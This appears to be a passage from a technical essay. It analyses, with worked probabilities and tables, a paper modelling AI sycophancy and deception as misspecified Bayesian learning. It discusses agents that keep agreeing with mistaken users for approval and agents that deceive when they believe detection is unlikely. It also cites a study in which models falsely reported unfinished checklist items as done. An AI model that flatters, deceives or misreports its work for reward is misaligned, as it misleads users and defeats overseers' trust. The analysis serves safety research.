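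The theorem applies to any two answers that an agent treats as opposites, whether or not either is true. Xu and colleagues reuse the same equations for hallucination, replacing agreement with a fluent false answer and correction with a truthful one that may be less polished. The theorem's relevance to honesty depends on whether real systems treat honesty and agreement as opposites.

### What kind of learner the theorem covers

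The guarantee in the top-left quarter is for a Bayesian learner whose starting belief gives some weight to every value of θ. A learner that ruled out all values below one half from the start would go on agreeing regardless of the evidence. The learner must also give old and new evidence equal weight, so that chance runs matter less as evidence accumulates. Chance runs would keep affecting an agent that remembered only its last ten exchanges. With p_H = 0.7 and p_S = 0.3, six or more of any ten exchanges favour agreement about 5% of the time, and the agent would then go back to agreeing.

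The learner must also choose the answer that looks better, however small the advantage. A language model that samples its answers at random may not do this. Esponda and Pouzo's chapter includes a version in which small random shocks to the payoffs occasionally change the agent's choice. Here, such shocks would make the agent in the safe quarter mostly honest instead of always honest, and it would lapse less often as the shocks became smaller.

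Unlike an agent with separate estimates, the one-parameter agent believes it would learn the same amount about θ from either answer, so it has no reason to experiment. Even if it plans ahead, it behaves like an agent that cares only about the next approval.

The theorem also requires a fixed environment, in which approval probabilities don't change over time or in response to the agent's earlier behavior. If users grew tired of flattery or got used to being corrected, the point (p_S, p_H) would move during training, and the theorem doesn't cover this.

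Xu and colleagues compare their agent to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. The policy-gradient methods in the previous section learn directly from rewards, without such a model, and their average direction of learning depends only on whether p_H is greater than p_S. The one-half condition applies to an assistant trained with these methods only if something inside the assistant, or in how it generalises from its rewards, behaves like θ.

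Finally, the agent must never question its model. Esponda and Pouzo make this assumption throughout their chapter and point to a growing literature on what happens without it. A simple check against the invented log of 200 exchanges would raise doubts about the model. The agent's best hypothesis predicts 58% approval for agreements and 42% for corrections, but the observed shares of 70% and 60% are about 2.7 and 3.3 standard errors above those predictions. An agent that could consider two separate probabilities would have good reason to switch to them.

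The check fails if the agent gives only one answer, because its best-fitting θ then matches the observed approval rate exactly and further data never reveals a problem. Xu and colleagues' practical test for misspecification has the same gap. The test is whether even the best hypothesis predicts approval wrongly for some single answer. The one-parameter model passes at every point in the square because θ can always match the approval rate of either answer alone, and the model goes wrong only when θ has to match both.

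## What happens when the condition for honesty fails

If users approve of agreement more than half the time and of corrections less than half the time, the one-parameter agent always ends up agreeing. The outcome is harder to predict when both approval probabilities are above one half or both are below it, because the agent's past answers can then tip its belief either way. Xu and colleagues identify the tipping point, q*, and classify the possible outcomes, but they don't follow the agent over time. The probabilities and waiting times that follow aren't in their paper but come from treating the agent's evidence as a running score.

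### The running score

The score rises by one for each exchange that the agent counts as evidence for agreement (an approved agreement or a rejected correction) and falls by one for each of the others. An agent that starts with a uniform prior over θ agrees when the score is positive and corrects when it is negative, and we assume it tosses a coin when the score is zero. A prejudiced agent starts from a score other than zero. In the earlier example, the initial belief had the weight of 50 exchanges, 40 of them favouring agreement, so the starting score is 40 − 10 = 30.

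Each agreement changes the score by 2p_S − 1 on average, and each correction changes it by 1 − 2p_H. If a share q of the answers are agreements, the average change per exchange is

q(2p_S − 1) + (1 − q)(1 − 2p_H)

This is zero when q = (p_H − 0.5)/(p_S + p_H − 1), which is q* again. When both probabilities are above one half, agreements raise the score and corrections lower it, so the agent tends to repeat whichever answer it gives. When both are below one half, these effects reverse, and giving either answer pushes the agent towards the other.

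### When users usually approve of both answers

If users approve of 80% of corrections and 60% of agreements, then q* = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Once more than three quarters of the answers in a long record are agreements, the agent expects more approval from agreeing, so it agrees again and the share rises further. An agent that agreed in 80 of its first 100 exchanges and in all later ones would have agreed in 98% of them after 1,000 exchanges. Its belief approaches θ = 0.6, so it infers that users would approve of 40% of corrections. They would actually approve of 80%, so the agent misses, on average, one approval in every five exchanges.

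*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) proves that when beliefs reinforce themselves in this way and every single-action equilibrium is strict, behaviour settles on one of those actions with probability 1. An equilibrium is strict if the agent would still prefer its action after a small change in its record, and both single-answer equilibria here are strict. The mixture at q* is also an equilibrium, but it is repelling, so learning settles there with probability zero. The agent therefore ends up either always agreeing or always correcting.

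Writing about hallucination, Xu and colleagues remark that the choice between two such outcomes may depend entirely on starting conditions or chance. We can calculate how much the starting score matters here. While the agent agrees, the score rises with probability 0.6 and falls with probability 0.4, so the chance that a score of k ever returns to zero is (0.4/0.6)^k. While it corrects, the chance that a score of −k ever returns to zero is (0.2/0.8)^k. Together, these give an agent that starts at zero a 77% chance of ending up honest. The chance is 51% with a starting score of 1 and 10% with a starting score of 5.

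With a starting score of 30, the chance of ending up honest is about four in a million. When users approved of 70% of corrections and 30% of agreements, the same prejudice wore off after about 75 exchanges. The users in this case like corrections even more, but they also like agreement, which makes the prejudice practically permanent.

By a theorem in Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter, any strict equilibrium has a nonzero chance of becoming permanent if the agent thinks its actions don't affect outcomes and its starting belief rules nothing out. The theorem applies here if we treat the change in the score as the outcome, because the agent expects the score to rise with probability θ whichever answer it gives.

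Xu and colleagues conclude that safety is a discrete phase rather than a continuous function of the size of the reward. The set of rationalizable answers does change abruptly when p_S passes one half, but the probability that the agent becomes sycophantic may change gradually or abruptly, depending on where the agent starts. p_H is 0.8 throughout the table.

| p_S | Chance of ending in agreement, starting score 0 | Chance of ending in agreement, starting score 30 |
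|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.51 | 3% | 71% |
| 0.55 | 13% | 99.8% |
| 0.60 | 23% | almost 100% |
| 0.80 | 50% | almost 100% |

A little too much approval for agreement does only a little harm if the agent starts with no bias toward agreeing. If it starts with a strong bias, the threshold at p_S = 1/2 is nearly as sharp as Xu and colleagues suggest. A developer who starts from a model that already flatters people therefore has more reason to worry about the exact value of p_S.

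### How much forced honesty ends the lock-in

Suppose a trainer makes a locked-in agent correct the user in a random share f of exchanges, whatever it believes. The agent agrees in the rest, so q = 1 − f. Its belief turns against agreement once q falls below q*, which requires

f > 1 − q* = (p_S − 0.5)/(p_S + p_H − 1)

With p_H = 0.8 and p_S = 0.6, the trainer must force more than 25% of answers to be honest. In the next table, the agent starts with 1,000 agreements and 600 approvals, which give it a score of 200.

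| Share of forced corrections | Best-fitting θ | Average change in score per exchange | Exchanges until the score reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.58 | +0.16 | the score keeps rising |
| 20% | 0.52 | +0.04 | the score keeps rising |
| 30% | 0.48 | −0.04 | about 5,000 |
| 50% | 0.40 | −0.20 | about 1,000 |
| 100% | 0.20 | −0.60 | about 333 |

The first row shows that this agent needs a larger share of forced corrections than one with separate estimates, for which 5% was plenty. At 20%, users approve of four out of five forced corrections, but the one-parameter agent still favors agreement because approved agreements outnumber approved corrections.

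The trainer needs fewer forced corrections if it forces them all at once. When it forces them 30% of the time, it needs about 1,500 to bring the score to zero, compared with 333 when it forces them every time, because the agreements the agent gives in between add to the evidence that the corrections have to overcome.

Once the score is negative, the agent corrects users on its own and the trainer can stop. Stopping at zero would be risky, because from there the agent relapses into permanent agreement 23% of the time. From a score of −5, the chance of even returning to zero is about one in a thousand.

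Smaller doses of forced corrections can work early in training, when chance still matters. At a score of 10, an agent left alone has a 2% chance of getting back to zero, and 20% forced corrections raise that chance to 45%. At a score of 200, the chance with 20% forced corrections is about one in ten million.

The required share also depends on how often users approve of each kind of answer. If they approve of 80% of corrections and 51% of agreements, just over 3% is enough. If they approve of nearly everything, say 95% of corrections and 90% of agreements, the required share rises to 47%. It stays below half as long as users approve of corrections more often than agreements. These figures assume that the agent learns from forced answers exactly as it learns from its own, and that the same users judge both.

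### How the same error can preserve honesty

The reverse happens with the invented users from the first section, who approve of 70% of agreements and 60% of corrections (q* is one third). An agent that always corrects them gets 60% approval, infers that agreement would earn 40%, and never finds out that it would earn 70%.

An agent ends up honest with these users about 32% of the time if its starting score is zero, and about 99% of the time if its starting score is −10. A trainer could also make an agent that already agrees with users honest, but would have to force more than two thirds of its answers to be honest. The agent would then stay honest after the forcing stopped, even though honesty earns less reward than agreeing.

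In the top-right quarter, the agent's error keeps it giving whichever answer it already gives. If a developer fixed the error without changing the reward, an agent trained on the first group of users would become honest, and an honest agent trained on the invented users would start to agree with them. The agent could also easily change without this fix. Random sampling of answers, for example, would reverse its belief if it made the agent agree in more than a third of its exchanges for long enough.

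### When users usually disapprove of both answers

Users who are hard to please might approve of 40% of corrections and 20% of agreements. An agent that always agrees gets 20% approval and infers that corrections would get 80%. If it then always corrects, it gets 40% and infers that agreement would get 60%, so in both cases it expects more approval from the answer it isn't giving.

Xu and colleagues call this a two-cycle without an equilibrium because they count only single answers as equilibria. But the mixture at q* is an equilibrium under Esponda and Pouzo's original definition and its restatement in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026). With these users, q* = (−0.1)/(−0.4) = 0.25. An agent that agrees in a quarter of its exchanges has a best-fitting θ of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5.

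An agent that keeps all its data approaches this mixture even without deliberately randomising. Suppose it begins with 100 agreements, of which users approve 20. The score is −60, so it switches to correcting. Each correction raises the score by only 0.2 on average, so the score returns to zero after about 300 corrections. By then, agreements make up a quarter of the record (100 of about 400 exchanges).

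From then on the score stays close to zero, because agreements push it down and corrections push it up. The agent corrects users for about five exchanges at a time and agrees with them for fewer than two. Users would see an assistant that, for no visible reason, tells roughly one in four mistaken people that they are right.

Esponda and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which an agent chooses between two actions and then sees a signal of 0 or 1. The first action succeeds if the signal is 0 and the second if it is 1. The signal is 1 three quarters of the time after the first action and one quarter of the time after the second, but the agent believes its action doesn't affect the signal. Each action therefore succeeds a quarter of the time, and the signals that follow either action make the other look better. This is the case p_S = p_H = 0.25 with different labels. The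 agent never settles on one action, but the share of the time it chooses each converges to one half with probability 1.

Their proof approximates the path of that share by a differential equation (strictly a differential inclusion, since the agent may do anything when it is indifferent). For the two-answer setting the equation is

dq/ds = 1 − q when q < q*, and dq/ds = −q when q > q*

Here s grows with the logarithm of the number of exchanges, because each new exchange changes a long record less than a short one. Every path leads to q*, whether it starts above or below it, so with the hard-to-please users the share of agreement converges to 0.25.

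The average approval at the mixture is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.35, compared with 0.40 for an agent that always corrects. This loss of 0.05 per exchange is much smaller than the locked-in agent's 0.2, and it shrinks as p_H approaches one half. If users approved of 49% of corrections and 20% of agreements, the agent would agree only about 3% of the time, although the condition for guaranteed honesty would still fail.

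This agent is also more likely to notice that something is wrong. At θ = 0.5 it expects 50% approval and gets 35%, a gap of three standard errors after 100 exchanges. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* contrasts Berk–Nash equilibrium, which allows such a gap, with a stricter requirement that beliefs match what the agent observes for every action it takes. The agent locked into agreement meets this requirement, while the mixture does not.

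### Keeping, fading and discarding old exchanges

The two-cycle appears if each new batch of data replaces the last. Suppose a developer collects feedback on 100 exchanges, fits θ to those alone, and uses the result to set the agent's answer for the next 100. After a batch of agreements, the estimate is about 0.2, so the agent gives corrections in the next batch. The estimate then rises to about 0.6, and the agent goes back to agreeing. Chance rarely interrupts this cycle, since a batch of 100 corrections gets more than 50 approvals, and so keeps the agent honest for another round, only about 2% of the time. Average approval is close to 0.30, lower than at the mixture, because half of the answers are agreements.

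In *Which misspecifications persist*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study populations that learn in a similar way, where each generation fits its model to the previous generation's data. If everyone in one generation agreed with these hard-to-please users, everyone in the next would correct them. A company that trained each version of an assistant only on feedback about the previous version could have the same problem.

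Neither forgetting nor batching is enough on its own to produce these swings. An agent that updates after every exchange and gradually gives older exchanges less weight stays near the mixture as long as the weights fade slowly, because its score still moves back towards zero from both sides. An agent that answers in batches of 100 but keeps its whole record gives about one batch of agreements for every three of corrections, so its overall share of agreements still approaches a quarter. Individual users would notice the batches, though, because everyone who wrote in the same period would get the same treatment.

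Xu and colleagues obtain the two-cycle by applying their best-response operator twice. At each step, the operator fits the belief only to data from the current answer, as if the agent had discarded everything earlier. But the learning theorem they take from Esponda and Pouzo's work on rationalizability concerns an agent whose belief fits the frequencies in its entire history. For that agent, the result on action frequencies predicts the mixture. Both answers are rationalizable in both mixed quarters, so the rationalizability theorem can't distinguish permanent agreement from endless switching.

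The share of honest answers can't always distinguish the two kinds of switching either. If users approved of a quarter of honest answers and a quarter of agreeing ones, an agent that kept its record and one that discarded every batch would both agree half the time. The first would switch every few exchanges, while the second would switch about once per batch, each time expecting 75% approval and getting 25%.

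## How the condition depends on what the agent can believe

The 0.5 in p_H > 0.5 > p_S comes from the agent's assumption that the two approval probabilities add up to 1. An agent could instead assume a different total, c, between 0 and 2, and believe that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of correction with probability c − θ. Xu and colleagues consider only c = 1, but their argument needs only small changes to cover other totals.

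### A different total

The agent now expects more approval from agreeing if θ is greater than c − θ, which means that θ is above c/2. The misfit of a hypothesis θ is

q·D(p_S‖θ) + (1 − q)·D(p_H‖c − θ)

The first term is smallest at θ = p_S and the second at θ = c − p_H. Each term grows as θ moves away from its minimum, so the best-fitting θ lies between these two values.

If p_H > c/2 > p_S, both of those values are below c/2, and so is everything between them. No mix of answers justifies agreement, so only honesty is rationalizable. If the condition fails, agreement survives for the same reasons as when c = 1, with c/2 in place of one half. The condition for guaranteed honesty is therefore

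p_H > c/2 > p_S

With c = 1.4, it becomes p_H > 0.7 > p_S. (This agent can only consider values of θ from 0.4 to 1, since no probability exceeds 1. If the evidence points outside that range, the belief stops at the nearer end, which is on the same side of 0.7.)

An agent with c = 1 can agree forever with the users who approve of 80% of corrections and 60% of agreements. An agent with c = 1.4 that has always agreed with them gets 60% approval, infers that corrections would get 80%, and starts correcting them. Raising c from 1 to 1.4 therefore guarantees honesty without changing the users or the reward.

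The higher total isn't safer in general. If users approve of 60% of corrections and 40% of agreements, the agent with c = 1 is sure to become honest. The agent with c = 1.4 gets 60% approval for corrections, infers that agreement would get 80%, and switches to agreeing. It then gets 40%, infers that corrections would get 100%, and switches back. The indifference point becomes

q* = (p_H − c/2)/(p_S + p_H − c)

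which is 0.25 here, so an agent that keeps its whole record ends up agreeing in a quarter of its exchanges.

In effect, c/2 is the agent's standard for a good approval rate. If one answer does better than that, the agent concludes that the other must do worse. The same argument works if the agent's hypotheses form a curve instead of a straight line, as long as lower approval for agreement always goes with higher approval for correction. The value at which the agent considers both answers equally popular then replaces c/2.

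### When the assumed total is right

If the true probabilities add up to c, the strict condition is the same as p_H > p_S. For c = 1, this holds on the line p_S + p_H = 1, where Xu and colleagues' one-parameter model is true.

Many populations of users are on that line. Some users would approve of either answer and others would reject both, and the true total is

p_S + p_H = 1 + (share who approve of both) − (share who approve of neither)

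The one-parameter model therefore gets both probabilities right whenever these two groups are equally large, even if together they include most users. A total of 1.4 means that the share of easygoing users is 40 percentage points higher than the share of irritable ones.

The agent can also rank the answers correctly when the total it assumes, c, is wrong. It is sure to settle on the more popular answer as long as c/2 lies between p_S and p_H. For approval rates of 80% and 60%, the true total is 1.4, but any c between 1.2 and 1.6 works. For rates of 71% and 69%, c has to be between 1.38 and 1.42. The agent therefore needs a more accurate estimate of how easily users are pleased when the two approval rates are closer together.

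### Adding a second parameter

The agent could learn the total instead of assuming it, which is the same as keeping a separate estimate for each answer. With this second parameter, the condition no longer depends on one half or any other fixed threshold. If the agent regularly gives both answers, it settles on whichever gets more approval.

But uncertainty about the total makes the guarantee harder to meet for an agent that doesn't explore. Suppose it allows totals from 0.8 to 1.2. If it always agrees and gets 45% approval, then its data are consistent with anything from 35% to 75% approval for corrections, and it can go on agreeing if it believes the lower figures. Working through the possibilities gives these conditions:

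| Totals the agent considers possible | Honesty is the only rationalizable answer if |
|---|---|
| 1 | p_H > 0.5 > p_S |
| 1.4 | p_H > 0.7 > p_S |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | p_H > 0.6 and p_S < 0.4 |
| 0 to 2 | never |

The last row describes the agent with fully separate estimates. The agent's model is correctly specified, but the problem is only weakly identified in Esponda and Pouzo's sense until the agent tries both answers. The second parameter also doesn't help when users actually prefer agreement.

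An agent with one parameter might eventually adopt a second by itself. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that uses one model and keeps a rival in reserve. The agent switches if the rival makes the whole record of observations more probable by more than a fixed factor. Ba proves that a model can survive against every possible rival only if the agent can settle into a self-confirming equilibrium under it, in which the model correctly predicts the results of what the agent actually does. The agent's starting belief must also be close to that equilibrium.

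An agent stuck agreeing with users meets this requirement, so the one-parameter model can persist when users usually approve of both answers. When users usually disapprove of both, the agent keeps switching between them and overestimating approval, so the correct model eventually replaces the one-parameter model.

In the first case, a few forced corrections can lead the agent to stop agreeing, provided it has a rival model to switch to. Suppose users approve of 80% of corrections and 60% of agreeing answers, and the trainer forces 5% of answers to be corrections. The best θ is then 0.58, which predicts 42% approval for corrections. After 1,000 exchanges, the best pair of separate probabilities typically makes the record about eight million times more likely than the best θ does. An agent with the two-probability model as a rival would almost certainly switch to it and then start correcting,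 while an agent without a rival would go on agreeing. Ba's agent doesn't experiment to compare models, so the corrections have to come from somewhere else.

### Removing the beliefs that justify the unsafe answer

Xu and colleagues prefer a different remedy, subjective model engineering. The developer restricts the agent's possible beliefs, rather than making them richer, so that no evidence can justify the unsafe answer. They prove their result for a model of deception, but the idea is easier to see with θ.

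Suppose the agent can only believe values of θ from 0 to 0.4. Its users approve of 90% of agreements and 10% of corrections, so θ = 0.9 fits the evidence best. The closest value the agent can believe is 0.4, at which it expects 40% approval for agreeing and 60% for correcting. It therefore corrects its users, and keeps doing so even though they approve only 10% of the time. It would do this whatever the two approval probabilities were, however badly the reward was designed.

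In the two-answer setting, a developer could get the same behaviour by deleting the option to agree. Restricting what the agent can believe is only interesting if the agent also uses its beliefs for other decisions, or if a developer can change beliefs more reliably than behaviour.

The restricted agent also overestimates approval for corrections, expecting 60% and getting 10%. If it could compare models as Ba's agent does, it would abandon the restriction. A restriction on separate estimates would be more durable. Suppose the agent could believe any pair of approval rates in which the rate for corrections is at least 10 percentage points higher than the rate for agreement. It would always correct users, and as long as they approved of at least 10% of corrections, it could predict their approval of corrections accurately. It would be wrong only about agreement, which it never tries.

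### Deception with a risk of detection

In Xu and colleagues' second model, the agent chooses between an honest action and a deceptive one. Honesty always yields V_H. Deception yields V_S if it succeeds and V_F if someone detects it, where V_S > V_H > V_F. The agent knows all three payoffs but has to learn p_catch, the true probability of detection.

If the agent believes that the probability of detection is θ, it expects deception to pay (1 − θ)V_S + θV_F. Setting this equal to V_H gives the critical risk, at which the agent is indifferent:

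p_critical = (V_S − V_H)/(V_S − V_F)

Xu and colleagues use payoffs of 100 for successful deception, 10 for honesty and −100 for detected deception. The critical risk of detection is then 90/200, or 0.45, and an agent that believes the risk is lower will deceive.

The agent can only believe values of θ within a fixed range. If it deceives, its belief moves to the value in that range closest to p_catch. If it never deceives, it gets no data on detection and can keep any belief in the range. Xu and colleagues assume that p_catch is above the critical risk, so honesty has the higher average payoff. Their Theorem 5.2 covers three cases. The table uses their payoffs and a true detection rate of 0.6, which gives deception an average payoff of −20.

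| Range of possible beliefs | Belief after much deception | Expected payoff of deception | Equilibrium action | Rationalizable actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 ("structurally overconfident") | 0.1 | 80 | deception | deception |
| 0.1 to 0.6 ("conflicted") | 0.6 | −20 | honesty | both |
| 0.9 to 1 ("structurally pessimistic") | 0.9 | −80 | honesty | honesty |

The overconfident agent loses 20 points per exchange on average but still expects to gain 80, because it can't believe the risk is above 10%. The pessimistic agent never deceives. From this, Xu and colleagues conclude that the system is safe if and only if every risk the agent can believe in is above the critical risk.

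The "only if" is too strong for the conflicted agent if it remembers its past. An optimistic belief can lead this agent to deceive, but deception produces evidence of detection. If it deceived infinitely often, its belief would approach 0.6 and it would stop, a contradiction. It therefore deceives only a finite number of times and ends up honest with probability 1. Rationalizability does not capture this because it depends on the share of deceptive actions, which falls towards zero in a long honest record, and it treats a share of zero as no evidence. The early deceptions could still do serious harm, so Xu and colleagues may have good reason to want a range that excludes them.

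In Xu and colleagues' formula, the size of penalties affects whether an agent deceives, although they say that deception depends on the agent's range of beliefs instead. If detected deception lost the agent 1,000 points instead of 100, the critical risk would be about 0.08. The overconfident agent, having learned to believe in a risk of 0.1, would then become honest. A larger reward for deception can also make the pessimistic agent deceive. If successful deception earned 2,000 points and the penalty stayed at 100, the critical risk would be about 0.95. An agent that believed in a 90% risk would expect 110 points from deceiving and only 10 from honesty. Pessimism therefore protects against any true detection rate only while rewards and penalties stay within limits that the developer has to anticipate.

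Ba's results suggest that the overconfident agent is more likely than the pessimistic one to discover its mistake. In one of Ba's applications, investors who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market stay out of it and never learn that they are wrong, while extreme optimists invest and find out. By the same reasoning, the pessimistic agent never deceives, so it would have no reason to question its restriction. The overconfident agent would see its deception detected 60% of the time, when its model allows at most 10%. It keeps deceiving only if it can never consider another model.

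### What the restriction blocks, and how to impose it

The pessimistic agent stays honest even when deception would earn more reward. With a detection rate of 0.2, deception earns 60 points on average and honesty earns 10, but the agent never learns this. For a developer who wants honesty even when it lowers reward, this is the purpose of the restriction.

The same insensitivity is harmful when the developer has misjudged which answer is right. The two-answer setting assumes that the agent has the correct information, but a real assistant may be out of date, and a user who rejects its correction may know better. If the assistant can't believe that users want agreement, it will attribute the disapproval to chance and keep contradicting users who are right. A false belief can make an agent dangerous even if its goal is harmless. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a pizza-delivery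 drone whose map labels a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. Restricting what an agent can believe may mean deliberately giving it a false belief.

Xu and colleagues describe three ways to restrict what an agent can believe, but they don't demonstrate any of them on a trained network. In their experiments, they only describe the restricted beliefs in a prompt.

One proposal splits the system into modules, including a risk assessor whose estimate can't fall below a fixed floor. This works only if the module that plans actions treats the estimate as accurate. If a developer trained both modules together for reward, the planner might learn that an estimate at the floor usually means there is little danger.

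They also suggest adding many examples of failure and caution to the pretraining data, so that the model starts with almost no weight on optimistic beliefs. This could delay such beliefs but not rule them out, because evidence can still increase any weight above zero. Suppose an agent initially considers θ = 0.4 a million times more likely than θ = 0.8, and its users behave as θ = 0.8 predicts. Each exchange shifts the log odds toward θ = 0.8 by 0.33 on average, so about 41 exchanges erase the initial advantage of θ = 0.4.

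The last proposal is to find the circuit in the network that represents the risk of detection or the value of agreeing, and disable it or hold its output constant. This could come closest to a real restriction, but it works only if some part of the network corresponds to θ and no other part can take over its function.

### Looking for the one-parameter belief in a language model

Xu and colleagues assume that language models confuse approval with accuracy. Persistent agreement with mistaken users doesn't confirm this, because an agent with separate estimates can also agree forever if it never tries correcting users, and so can an agent trained on users who prefer agreement. Evidence for the one-parameter belief has to come from cases where it predicts different behavior.

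One such case is when an agent gets feedback only on agreement. Suppose users approve of 16 out of 20 agreements, and the agent then has to predict how often they would approve of corrections. With uniform priors, the one-parameter agent predicts 23%. An agent with separate estimates predicts 50%, because it has no data on corrections. An agent that treats the approvals as evidence that these users are easily pleased predicts more than 50%.

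Researchers could also compare choices after records that contain both answers. In the invented records below, the one-parameter agent chooses differently from the alternatives.

| Record shown to the model | One parameter | Separate estimates | Copies the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 agreements (48 approved), 20 corrections (16 approved) | agrees | corrects | agrees |
| 80 agreements (24 approved), 20 corrections (4 approved) | corrects | agrees | agrees |

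The best-fitting θ is 0.52 in the first record, although corrections have the higher approval rate, and 0.40 in the second, although agreements do. A model with a fixed tendency to agree would agree both times. One competing explanation remains, which is that a model might repeat its usual answer if that answer mostly succeeds and switch otherwise, without predicting approval.

To separate these, researchers would need the model's predictions as well as its choices, but the predictions it states may have little connection to how it chooses. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether the two match. The researchers ask a model for a probability in one context and for a decision about the same case in another. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows that is relevant to the decision, then someone who knows that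 probability shouldn't be able to predict the outcome any better by also seeing the decision. The model's choices should also shift consistently as the probability rises. The test doesn't require knowing what the model values, and it allows for some randomness in its choices.

On medical diagnosis tasks, Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions reflected information missing from their stated probabilities, although the gap was small for the strongest models. In the flat-earth exchange, the unknown could be whether a particular user would approve of a correction. If a model's statements passed the test and its predictions for the two answers always moved in opposite directions by equal amounts, that would be fairly good evidence for the one-parameter belief. Passing the test alone wouldn't prove it, because a model that chose and reported at random would also satisfy the first requirement.

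Prompting tests only how a model responds to a record in its context, whereas ordinary training changes its weights. Developers often train reward models on comparisons in which one answer wins whenever the other loses, and this could conceivably teach a network to treat the answers as opposites. A direct experiment would train a copy of a model only on cases where it agrees with mistaken users, with approval in 30% of those cases. The basic policy-gradient update would make the copy agree more often, or leave it unchanged if the trainer subtracted the average reward. If the copy began to correct users instead, it would have inferred something about correcting them, for which it had received no reward, as the one-parameter agent does.

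## Experiments with language models that learn from approval in context

Fine-tuning copies of a model is slow and expensive. A cheaper way to show a model what users approve of is to put a list of past answers and their scores in the prompt, which may change how it answers the next question. This is called in-context learning. The model's weights stay the same, so whatever it learns is lost when the list is removed. Xu and colleagues tested their theorem this way. They treat the list as the agent's current belief, citing research that describes in-context learning as an implicit form of Bayesian inference.

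Scores in the prompt can change what a model does. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave four OpenAI models tasks, showed them their reward, asked them to reflect if it was low, and let them try again in the same context. In one task, the model had to check whether everything on a list was done. Some items were not done, and the model could earn a high reward only by falsely reporting that they were. GPT-4o mini never falsified the list in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of its sequences of attempts with feedback. The highest rate among the other three models was 97%. Another task rewarded agreement with a user's philosophical views, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also found the rewarded answer more often when they could try again.

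Honesty earned no reward in these tasks, so they are close to the case where p_S = 1 and p_H = 0. Nearly every learner described so far would end up dishonest in that case, so an experiment has to vary both approval probabilities to tell the learners apart.

### Agree or correct

In each exchange of Xu and colleagues' Experiment I, a user states a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the model replies with one of two words, AGREE or CORRECT. A program, not a person, then scores the reply 1 or 0 at random, with probability p_S of a 1 after AGREE and p_H after CORRECT. The prompt instructs the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at the history to see what "ACTUALLY gets rewarded".

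The researchers used 10 values for each probability, which gives 100 pairs. For each pair they ran 10 sequences of 50 exchanges, and at each step the model saw only the previous 10 exchanges. That makes 50,000 exchanges per question. The six models were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. The researchers set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 0.1, and saw similar patterns at 0.5.

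In the last fifth of each sequence, about ten exchanges, they measured the share of answers that were AGREE and the switching rate, which is how often the model gave a different answer from the one just before.

When users approved of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time, the median rate of agreement was close to zero in all six models. When these probabilities were reversed, the models agreed almost every time. They rarely switched between agreeing and correcting in either case. When both probabilities were above one half, agreement rates varied widely, and Xu and colleagues report that models often became locked into agreeing. Agreement rates also varied widely when both were below one half, and the median switching rate was highest in this case.

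Xu and colleagues consider this a close match to their theorem and say it definitively rules out standard equilibrium models, in which agents have correct beliefs.

### What the four quarters can distinguish

Half of the grid can't distinguish the two theories, because an agent with correct beliefs also always corrects in the top-left quarter and always agrees in the bottom-right one. The near-zero and near-total rates of agreement there show that the models respond to their scores, but they don't show how the models do so.

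The evidence therefore has to come from the two mixed quarters, and Xu and colleagues rely heavily on the wide spread of agreement rates there. But the line p_S = p_H divides each quarter in two, and an agent with correct beliefs would always agree on one side of the line and never on the other. If the grid is evenly spaced, each quarter has 25 points, with 10 above the line, 10 below it and 5 on it. The middle half of the agreement rates would then run from 0% to 100%, even though such an agent has only one equilibrium at every point off the line.

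A wide spread in the bottom-left quarter is slightly odd given the theorem. An agent that steadily alternated between the two answers would agree about half the time at every point, so its agreement rates would vary little. A slower cycle could produce more spread, because the ten exchanges measured might contain mostly one answer.

If there are two equilibria, repeated runs should end differently. At p_S = 0.6 and p_H = 0.8, for example, some of the ten sequences should end in steady agreement and others in steady correction. An average agreement rate of 50% wouldn't be enough to show this, since ten sequences that each mix the answers evenly would have the same average. Steady but different endings would be good evidence of lock-in, though an agent with separate estimates can also get locked in if it never tries the other answer.

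The short history makes lock-in harder to test. The theorem concerns an agent that learns from its whole record, but these models had only ten exchanges in context. Suppose a one-parameter agent has the same limit and the same approval probabilities, 0.6 and 0.8. If it has always agreed, it starts correcting when fewer than five of the ten exchanges were approved, which has about a 17% chance of happening in any given set of ten. Four separate sets of ten come before the measurement begins, so the agent would abandon agreement at least once in more than half of the runs, whereas with a complete record it could go on agreeing forever.

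A short history also makes a well-specified agent look worse. If an agent keeps separate estimates for agreement and correction and sees five of each at these approval rates, agreement will have more approvals 14% of the time and tie with correction 21% of the time. The agent would sometimes agree even though corrections earn more approval, and its behaviour would change gradually across the line p_S = p_H.

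### An agent that repeats what worked

A much simpler agent with no beliefs about approval might produce the same results. It repeats its last answer if the user approved and switches if the user disapproved, a rule psychologists call win-stay, lose-shift.

This repeat-or-switch agent leaves agreement with probability 1 − p_S and leaves correction with probability 1 − p_H. In the long run it must move in each direction equally often, so

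q(1 − p_S) = (1 − q)(1 − p_H)

q = (1 − p_H)/(2 − p_S − p_H)

It switches after an agreement in q(1 − p_S) of its exchanges, and after a correction equally often. Its switching rate is therefore

2(1 − p_S)(1 − p_H)/(2 − p_S − p_H)

The table gives its behaviour at one point in each quarter.

| p_S | p_H | Share of agreement | Switching rate | What Xu and colleagues report for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
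| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 32% | median agreement near zero, little switching |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 32% | almost always agreement, little switching |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 20% | agreement varies widely |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 80% | agreement varies widely, most switching |

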